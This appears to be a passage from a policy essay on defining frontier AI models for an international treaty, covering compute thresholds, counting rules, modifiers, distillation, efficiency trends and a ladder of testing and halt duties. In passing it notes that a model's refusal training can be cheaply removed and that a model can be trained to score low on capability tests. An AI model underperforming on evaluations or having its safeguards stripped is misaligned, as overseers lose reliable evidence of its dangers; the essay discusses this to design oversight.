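When its first long training run ends, the model in the example has used more than nine times the compute that triggers the European presumption, but is 4% short of the American threshold. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that succeeded. If this further training uses another 10%, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model also crosses the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

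European and American laws count this later training. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the first large training run starts, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Otherwise a company could release successive versions of a model, each with a little more training, and never cross the threshold.

Deciding when a model starts to count is harder. Under the European rules, a developer has to estimate the total compute before the large run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. The American definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has "initiated" the training of a frontier model. In the example, the first run is not enough by itself, so the developer could say it had not yet decided on the extra 10%. Counting planned compute, as the Commission does, would make that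 excuse harder to use. A developer could still change its plans later, so the Commission also tells developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. Its specific answers are these:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's own weights | Testing, including red-teaming |
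| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model from which this one learns by distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed data experiments that only taught the staff something |

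**Synthetic data** is text that an AI model generates for training another model. Generating it takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model generating it is not being trained. If the developer in the example uses an existing model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would count all of this compute even if the developer kept only a tenth of the text, because the developer had to generate all the text to select the best part. The total would then be 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP before any later training. The Illinois General Assembly definition lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. The developer could therefore argue that its model is below 10^26 FLOP in Illinois, even though it is above that level under the European method.

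The exception for public data exists because nobody can reliably separate that data from everything else on the internet. The exception also lets a developer lower its total by publishing the data it generated.

Compute from a **failed training run** counts under the Commission's approach if the developer saves the half-trained weights and starts again from them, but not if the run leaves only lessons for the engineers. An inspector would have to rely on the company's own records to know which happened.

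### Who is responsible for a modified model

Companies often take another developer's model and train it further. The European Commission makes the modifier responsible when the new training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 3.2 × 10^25. A modifier that neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. This lower cutoff gives modifiers a reason to find out the original compute. A modifier that exceeds the cutoff must notify the Commission and take on the same kinds of duties as the original developer, although its paperwork covers only the modification.

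The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's compute. That threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's trained refusal to help with weapons takes only a tiny fraction of that compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore hold someone responsible for a small but dangerous modification, but that person may be anonymous and is unlikely to have filed a notification.

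The second Senate amendment to Illinois's SB 315 made an unaffiliated modifier, not the original developer, responsible for a modified model, according to Illinois General Assembly records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 21 May, deleted that clause, and the remaining wording can be read in two ways. Because the compute total includes the original run as well as later changes, a small firm that spends a few thousand dollars adjusting a model above 10^26 operations may have "trained" a frontier model. Alternatively, "trained" may cover only the company that did most of the work. The small firm would avoid most of the bill's duties because its revenue is low, but a treaty without a revenue test would need to choose one reading.

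Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a harder case because the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with far less compute. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which come from the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes another 1.6 × 10^24, for a total of 4.3 × 10^24, which is below every threshold in the table. The Commission doesn't count the compute that went into the large model, so it could cover the small one only by designating it.

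New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments later removed that clause. It had weaknesses, because the price of distillation falls over time and a developer that copies a rival's model through its public interface is unlikely to report it. Still, distillation is a likely way for frontier abilities to spread beyond the companies that a treaty covers, and a definition based on compute alone would miss distilled models.

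### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties, such as supplying technical documentation to regulators. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. According to the European Commission, this excludes licences that allow only research or require large companies to pay. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the model in the example would have the full set of duties in Europe whether its developer published the weights or sold access to it.

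That is the right rule for a treaty, because publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable. Publishing them does make some duties harder to carry out. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault or cut off a dangerous user, while the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. For open-weight models, most of the protection has to come from checks before release, so the duties need to begin before then.

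The AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that make a model available in the EU, including by uploading it to a public repository. If the developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. That company is then responsible for a model it did not train, perhaps without the original developer's records. An agreement that bound the country where the model was trained could require the developer to keep and share those records.

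### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act is weakest on models that companies keep for themselves. Its definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission narrows this gap by counting a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would probably cover a customer-service model that staff consult, but might not cover a model used to design the company's next model. An accident with the second model could be just as serious, and its weights could be just as easy to steal.

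American state laws apply from training onwards, so a model can meet the definition without being released. The Illinois law requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their published safety frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In California, developers send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to the state's emergency services office, and a California State Assembly analysis says the summaries stay confidential. New York's Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it would not cover a model that a company trains and uses entirely in Texas.

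The American starting point is better for a treaty, because a government that had to report only released models could comply without telling its partners about the most capable model in the country if that model was unreleased.

### Wording that states could share

Existing texts already contain most of what a common definition needs. A version that combined them might read:

- **Model:** a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train it. It is also any general-purpose model that the agreement's technical body designates because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.
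- **Total:** developers count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including later training and private synthetic data. They leave out testing, and experiments from which they keep neither weights nor data.
- **Developer:** duties begin when training begins, for companies and public bodies alike, whether or not anyone outside will use the model.
- **Modifier:** anyone who adds more than a third of the original compute, or who materially increases the danger by other means, is responsible for the modified model.

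The 10^26 figure is the easier part to defend, since three American states and South Korea already use it. Europe could keep 10^25 as a stricter national rule. In a few years, though, either number may no longer pick out the right models.

Designation would be much harder to negotiate, because it would let an international body impose duties on a company that had stayed below the published line. The United States would find that power particularly hard to accept while its own test is secret. But the definition would miss distilled models without it. Designation would still not cover specialised models for designing proteins or viruses, which also worry Palacio, because they are not general-purpose, however much compute it took to train them. They would need a separate definition to be covered by Palacio's other demand, for independent testing of anything that endangers biological safety.

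## Can a definition based on computing power last?

Governments count training compute because it has been a usable guide to which models could be dangerous, and a definition built on it will last only while that stays true. The 10^26 FLOP figure comes from an American executive order of October 2023, and the EU settled on 10^25 at about the same time. Training methods have changed considerably since then.

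### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. It starts from scaling laws, the observed relationship between a model's training compute and how well it predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, because they can do more harm in the wrong hands and because more people come to rely on them. All these links are loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

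Their practical arguments are stronger. A developer has to budget for a large run's compute in advance, so a regulator can learn of the model before it exists, which no test of ability allows. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. A developer that evades the threshold by using less compute with the same methods also gets a worse model, whereas one that wants a low test score can train its model to do badly on the test. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, so the threshold did not affect universities and small firms.

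Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests should then determine what safeguards those models need. The filter can still work if it catches some harmless models, but it fails if dangerous ones regularly fall below the threshold.

### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) called existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models were already beating much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker attributed such results to better data and to techniques that developers apply outside the main training run. She also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over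 any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for, since a duty to notify does not need a precise measure of risk. Their point is fair but limited. One of Hooker's complaints is also out of date. No model in use met the American threshold in 2024, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the largest runs have now probably passed it. Her comparisons between models have held up better. They mostly set a newer small model against an older large one, so they are really evidence of how fast training methods improve, which is the main threat to any fixed threshold.

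### How fast training gets cheaper

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later (10^26 ÷ 3 ÷ 3), just above the European threshold. A year after that, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, below every general threshold now in law.

The estimate of threefold a year is older, but treaty designers still use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Anson Ho, whose 2024 paper with colleagues produced the threefold figure, now thinks the rate is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks trends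 in AI, his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, two years later |
|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Threefold (2024 estimate) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 1 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 4 × 10^22 |

Other estimates fall across the same range. The *International AI Safety Report* cites two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about ninefold among the most efficient models of their time, though anything from 3 to 40 remained possible. The highest figure, about sixtyfold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later developers reach a level that others have already reached. That is arguably the rate that matters for a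 treaty about the spread of dangerous abilities.

The estimates vary so much because few developers publish their compute and benchmarks go out of date too quickly to track long trends. Extrapolating from a single comparison can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a 240-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

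Efficiency gains may also go mostly to those who train at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, and that one switch accounted for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. If large developers do benefit most, small developers catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly too. But as Ho notes, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion extrapolates to 10^23, so it would be rash to relax a treaty on that basis.

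Chips also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, this would cut the cost of the $70 million training run to about $4.6 million after two years. With a tenfold annual gain, the run would cost about $400,000, which many groups that no one would list as frontier developers could afford.

These rates are separate from the fall in the cost of running a finished model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, partly because chips improve and sellers compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition should already have removed the profit from their prices. It then divides out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*,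 which compares such estimates, puts the remaining efficiency gain at around threefold a year. That gain still concerns running models, so it does not belong in a formula for adjusting a training threshold.

### Distillation and compute at run time

Distillation makes the problem worse, because it gives a small model abilities that a larger model needed much more compute to develop. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Today's frontier models may not compress so well. Distillation also requires a larger model to start from, so it spreads abilities more than it extends them. A treaty that covered the larger model would at least give governments a chance to examine its abilities before they spread.

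Developers can also improve a trained model's performance by using more compute each time it runs. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might let a model trained below a threshold match models above it. A model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute, but developers now build models to benefit from the extra time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

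Counting run-time compute as well is a poor fix, because run-time compute depends on each customer and each task, whereas a developer knows its training total once training ends. The same model could count as a frontier model when a laboratory sets it a week-long problem, but not when a customer gives it a shorter task.

OpenAI's releases show how loosely compute can track ability. Had GPT-5 followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining (the first long run on general data) would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. It used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and OpenAI put its effort into further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count pretraining alone, because later training usually added about 1%. That advice is now out of date, and the European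 Commission's decision to count everything looks wiser. Still, Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in the compute behind the biggest models at about fivefold a year. Compute remains a fair guide to which models are at the frontier, but it has become a poor guide to what models below it can do.

### When developers stop publishing

Leading developers now rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have. Where a developer gave too little detail, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

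An error of that size can decide whether a model crosses a hard threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but allowing for a factor of 2.2 either way, the true total could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The American threshold of 10^26 falls within that range. GPT-5's position is also unclear. If it used less than 6.4 × 10^25, it is below the threshold. If it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26, it is at about the threshold.

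This objection is more to secrecy than to compute. A regulator can require developers to hand over their records, as the EU does, instead of guessing. The problem is worse between states, because a government that doubts another's list of frontier models can rely only on estimates like Epoch's.

### How many models a fixed number would catch

Some dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold, while a growing number of models exceed it. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected how much compute the world would use for training, assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

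| Threshold | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) new that year | 15 (7–35) new that year |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The first three rows count every model released so far, while the last counts only one year's releases, so its figures are not quite as small as they look. The last row matters because its figures stay level.

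So far the forecast has held up reasonably well, though the evidence is thin. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10^25 for the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. For the end of 2025 they expected between 32 and 64. Epoch's list of 33 includes nothing released after about the middle of that year, so the count was already within the range by then, and including the 22 doubtful models would raise it to 55. The evidence for 10^26 is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring mentioned a handful of such models in 2026, fewer than the 12 to 38 forecast for the end of that year, but a passing remark is weak evidence of the total. If developers keep following GPT-5's example and train smaller models for longer, the forecast will prove too high.

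Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The two forecasts agree closely, but both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so any errors in it would affect both. Both also exclude modified versions of existing models, so a treaty that made modifiers responsible for them would cover more models.

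### What the alternatives would cost

A **relative threshold** would cover any model within a certain factor, for example ten, of the largest training run so far. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing it for three months at a time, so that developers can tell in advance whether their models will count. This approach keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering older models as the largest run grows, even though they are no safer than before. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exclude every model known today. Everyone would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may well keep secret. Hooker's version would use a percentile of each year's models and combine compute with several measures of performance. That reduces the influence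 of a single giant run but gives governments more details to agree on.

A capability test measures danger much more directly than computing power does, but it can't be run until a model has been trained. Heim and Koessler also note that small changes in wording can alter the results, developers can choose flattering tests, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Capability tests are better for deciding what a developer must do next than for deciding which developers to scrutinize. Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts the raw computing total for better methods, but they advise regulators against using it for now because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

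A **test of the developer** defines coverage by company instead of by model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Once a company qualifies, the same duties can cover its distilled models, its heavy use of run-time compute and the models it keeps in-house. The gap between large developers and everyone else is also very wide at present. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend the $1 billion that the FRONTIER Act sets as its three-year threshold in about nine days.

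Spending thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed it. Companies can also split themselves up, and state laboratories keep accounts that outsiders cannot inspect. Total computing capacity would be a better measure for a treaty, because it applies equally to a firm and a ministry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents outside estimates of that capacity for five leading developers. All five are American, so the estimates would be of little help with China, which would cause the most argument. No test of size would catch a small group that trains something dangerous for a few million dollars.

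**Designation by a technical body** could catch that group, if somebody noticed it. The EU already lists what its officials should weigh, including the quality of the training data, the model's abilities and its reach. They presume reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. Developers lose certainty under this system, and the body will face lobbying over every borderline case, so designation is best kept for exceptions.

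Biological models need a separate definition, and compute is a doubtful basis for it. The 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Specialised biology tools use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good measure of what these tools can do, since data quality matters more. A treaty would probably do better to define biological models by what they can design.

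### Changing the number without a new treaty

Any figure in the agreement will need revising, and amending a treaty usually requires each state to ratify the change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratification, through an "adjustment" under Article 2(9). Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties seek consensus and, failing that, can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. The parties first used the procedure in 1990.

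An AI agreement could copy this division. The main text would define training compute and set out who owes which duties, and an adjustable annex would contain the compute threshold. The timetable and the double majority would need changing. Six months' notice and six months' delay add up to a year, in which, on Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold. If the double majority were split between states with frontier developers and states without, and only the United States and China were in the first group, both would have to agree to any adjustment.

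The EU's procedure is quicker. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule made under powers granted by the legislature. Parliament or the member states' Council can block the act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This procedure works because the Commission answers to a legislature and a court. A treaty's technical body would answer to governments that may not trust one another, so they would probably insist on limiting how far it could move the threshold in a single step.

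The agreement would also have to specify whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler point out that efficiency gains give reasons for both, since the same danger takes less compute each year, which argues for lowering the threshold, while more small developers can afford to cross it, which argues for raising it. The AI Act leaves the direction open and confuses the issue by mentioning hardware efficiency, which makes compute cheaper but doesn't make a given amount of it more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, which is the wrong direction for safety.

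The conflict eases if developers have to do little more than file a notice when a model crosses the threshold. An office can read 165 notices, though it could not thoroughly test 165 models. The parties could then instruct the technical body to review the threshold every six months and to lower it whenever tests find a model below it with abilities that had caused concern in models above it. The body could raise the threshold only after showing that the newly exempt models were harmless, and a backlog of notices would not be evidence of that.

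## What would trigger closer scrutiny, and what would follow?

When a developer reports that a model will pass 10^26 FLOP, the authorities learn little more than that the model exists. Palacio's second element, thresholds for enhanced scrutiny, concerns what happens next. An agreement would have to state what triggers each further duty and when the developer can no longer decide alone whether to continue.

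### Compute, capability and risk

Proposals for AI agreements use the word "threshold" for three different things:

- A **compute threshold** is the kind already in law, such as 10^26 FLOP.
- A **capability threshold** is a level of demonstrated dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen.
- A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be.

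Governments ultimately care about risk, and some industries regulate it directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives the example of American nuclear regulators, who aim to keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If a country had 100 reactors and each only just met this goal, it could expect about one such accident a century. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk because they know how often its pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine.

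Nobody can yet do that calculation for an AI model. It would require knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how likely they would be to succeed with and without it, and how likely the model is to cause harm by itself. An agreement therefore has to use compute and capability instead. As Heim and Koessler recommend, it should use compute to select which models testers examine, and the test results to determine which duties follow.

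Risk still matters after a model crosses a capability threshold, because two models with identical test results can pose different levels of danger. Suppose both can help a novice make a pathogen. One company runs its model on its own servers, filters questions about biology and closes suspicious accounts. Another publishes its model's weights, and users strip out the safeguards. Both models cross the threshold, but only the first company could plausibly argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

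Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls such conditional promises "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a certain ability, its developer must take a certain action, such as pausing training or improving security. A government that expects dangerous abilities within a year can sign the same text as one that never expects them, because the second government believes it will never have to act. The weakness of these commitments is that they depend on capability evaluations, which Open Philanthropy warns are not on track for that role.

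### A ladder of duties

The ladder below combines steps from several proposals.

| Step | Trigger | Duty | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Planned compute above the threshold | Notify the authorities before training | Developer |
| Screening | Training begins | Run short capability tests at fixed intervals | Developer |
| Independent testing | A result above an early-warning level | Admit outside testers and protect the weights more strictly | Developer, but the authorities see the results |
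| Approval | A result above a hazard level | Submit a safety case | National authority |
| Halt | The authority rejects the safety case | Stop training and use, and secure the weights | National authority, as the treaty requires |

In the earlier example, a developer plans to use about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 400 billion parameters. The company registers the model before training. Every few weeks during training, staff test its abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. Halfway through, it exceeds the early-warning level in biology. The company then gives outside testers access. It also tightens its security, because a thief could already use the weights. If the finished model exceeds the hazard level, the company must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptably low. Independent experts can accept it, ask for more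 safeguards or reject it.

The gap between early warning and hazard gives everyone time to prepare. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, applies the same idea to developers that are still behind the frontier. It starts with a threshold for general capability, which takes few resources to check, and adds "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazard thresholds.

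The ladder also settles a dispute over who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to show a model is dangerous before they can intervene, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Miotti and Wasil accept that the best evidence would be an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot yet give. Under the ladder, authorities need some sign of danger to move a model up to independent testing, but from the approval step onwards the developer has to show that the model is safe enough.

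### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, accepted most of these steps in May 2024, when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risks below the thresholds.

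The commitments are voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds. A company can define them by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". It can change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

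The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the companies still choose the thresholds.

Developers set different thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers models that give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to significant help for people with a basic technical background. Meta's 2025 framework sets a higher bar. It applies only to models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, which excludes a model that only matches the help available elsewhere. The same model could therefore need extra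 safeguards at OpenAI but not at Meta.

Companies have also changed their thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk and covered persuasion. The 2025 version kept two levels and no longer tracked persuasion as a category. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to that clause, but it shows how thresholds set by individual companies can all weaken together. Anthropic was more cautious in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold.

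At least one AI company has recently paused work voluntarily. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They said the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Their essay names no outside verifier, so other companies and governments must rely on OpenAI's own account of why it stopped and what made it safe to resume.

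### Turning "meaningful help to a novice" into a number

Honest testers could disagree about what phrases such as "meaningful help" mean. Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would convince policymakers. His example is a randomised controlled trial of whether a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. The figures below are invented to illustrate the choices treaty negotiators would have to make.

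The trial would use a harmless laboratory procedure that requires skills similar to those needed to make a pathogen, because asking volunteers to make one would be unethical. The volunteers would have science degrees but no laboratory experience. The organisers would randomly assign them to work with the model or, as a control group, without it, and experts would then judge who completed the procedure.

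If the control group can use last year's AI models, each new model may add so little help that none crosses the threshold, even though the total help available grows every year. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids that problem, but it gets harder to make over time because search engines now include AI and organisers would have to recreate an older internet.

Suppose the treaty sets the hazard level at a rise of ten percentage points in the completion rate. In the trial, 10 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The measured rise is only five points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 points. Because the true rise could be above or below ten points, the model passes if the authorities have to prove danger but fails if the developer has to prove safety.

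With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 9.6 points, and the model would pass under either rule. A developer will therefore pay for 800 volunteers if it bears the burden of proving safety, but will prefer 200 if it benefits from doubt.

The effect could also be measured in relative terms instead of percentage points. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% is only two points, but it triples the number of people who succeed, which could matter more if many people try.

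Users may find ways to get better results from a model than the testers did, and the developer may improve it after the trial. The treaty could allow for this with a safety margin, setting the early-warning level at five points, half the hazard level. The model in the smaller trial would just reach that level, which would trigger independent testing.

**The cost of errors.** A false alarm delays a harmless model, while a miss releases a dangerous one. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model really is above the hazard level. If p is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth their cost when:

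p × $10 billion > $50 million

That is true whenever p is above 0.5%. A halt that prevents the same loss but costs $5 billion is worth it only if p is above 50%. The ladder is needed because weak evidence can justify a cheap duty, while an expensive one needs stronger evidence.

Because false alarms mostly harm the developer and missed dangers mostly harm the public, a company that picks its own threshold has a reason to set it too high, however sincere its staff are. Common thresholds would correct for this, though governments would still argue over the figures. Anyone who thinks a missed danger could lead to human extinction will consider the potential loss so great that even a small probability justifies a halt.

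A trial with hundreds of volunteers is too slow to repeat for every new model. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is much easier than coaching someone in a laboratory. Testers could therefore use written tests to clear weaker models and run trials only on the rest. This may save little time with frontier models, given the help with laboratory protocols that Strategic Foresight Group reports. Shared standards should set out how testers run and compare these evaluations.

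### Where other designs put the steps

The Centre for Future Generations recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the Seoul summit. Its paper for the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, proposes that governments start with interim thresholds and improve them over time. It combines an upper limit on training compute with three abilities: self-replication, helping with biological synthesis, and altering and improving the model's own code. National regulators would apply the thresholds, and a model that one country had declared low-risk could enter another country's market without further procedures.

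The third ability shows how quickly a threshold expressed in words can lose its meaning. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, reports that AI agents can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and that AI is already speeding up parts of the work on its successors. OpenAI's agents have crossed CFG's threshold on a loose reading, but not on a strict one that requires a model to improve itself without human help, since Lehane says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. CFG wants experts to turn its thresholds into numbers where possible.

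The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), comes closest to a full series of thresholds with requirements attached. IDAIS brings together senior scientists from China and the West, so the statement is some evidence that the idea can win support in both. States would register models and agree on "tripwires". Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, developers would have to make a high-confidence safety case before deployment, and states could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training. IDAIS asks for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, which developers cannot currently provide for loss of control.

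*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a **Conditional AI Safety Treaty** with a compute threshold set by the AI safety institutes that several governments have established. The institutes would test every model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would also apply to military models and to any international laboratory.

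The treaty's halt depends on the word "unacceptable", which the treaty does not define. The proposal suggests that institutes might ask for safety cases showing that risk stays below quantified levels, as nuclear regulators do, but nobody has yet calculated such a level for AI. Without one, an American institute and a Chinese institute could reach opposite verdicts on similar models, and each would probably be more lenient toward models from its own country.

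Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, avoid that judgement by making compute the trigger for the ban itself. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft has three bands:

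- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without approval.
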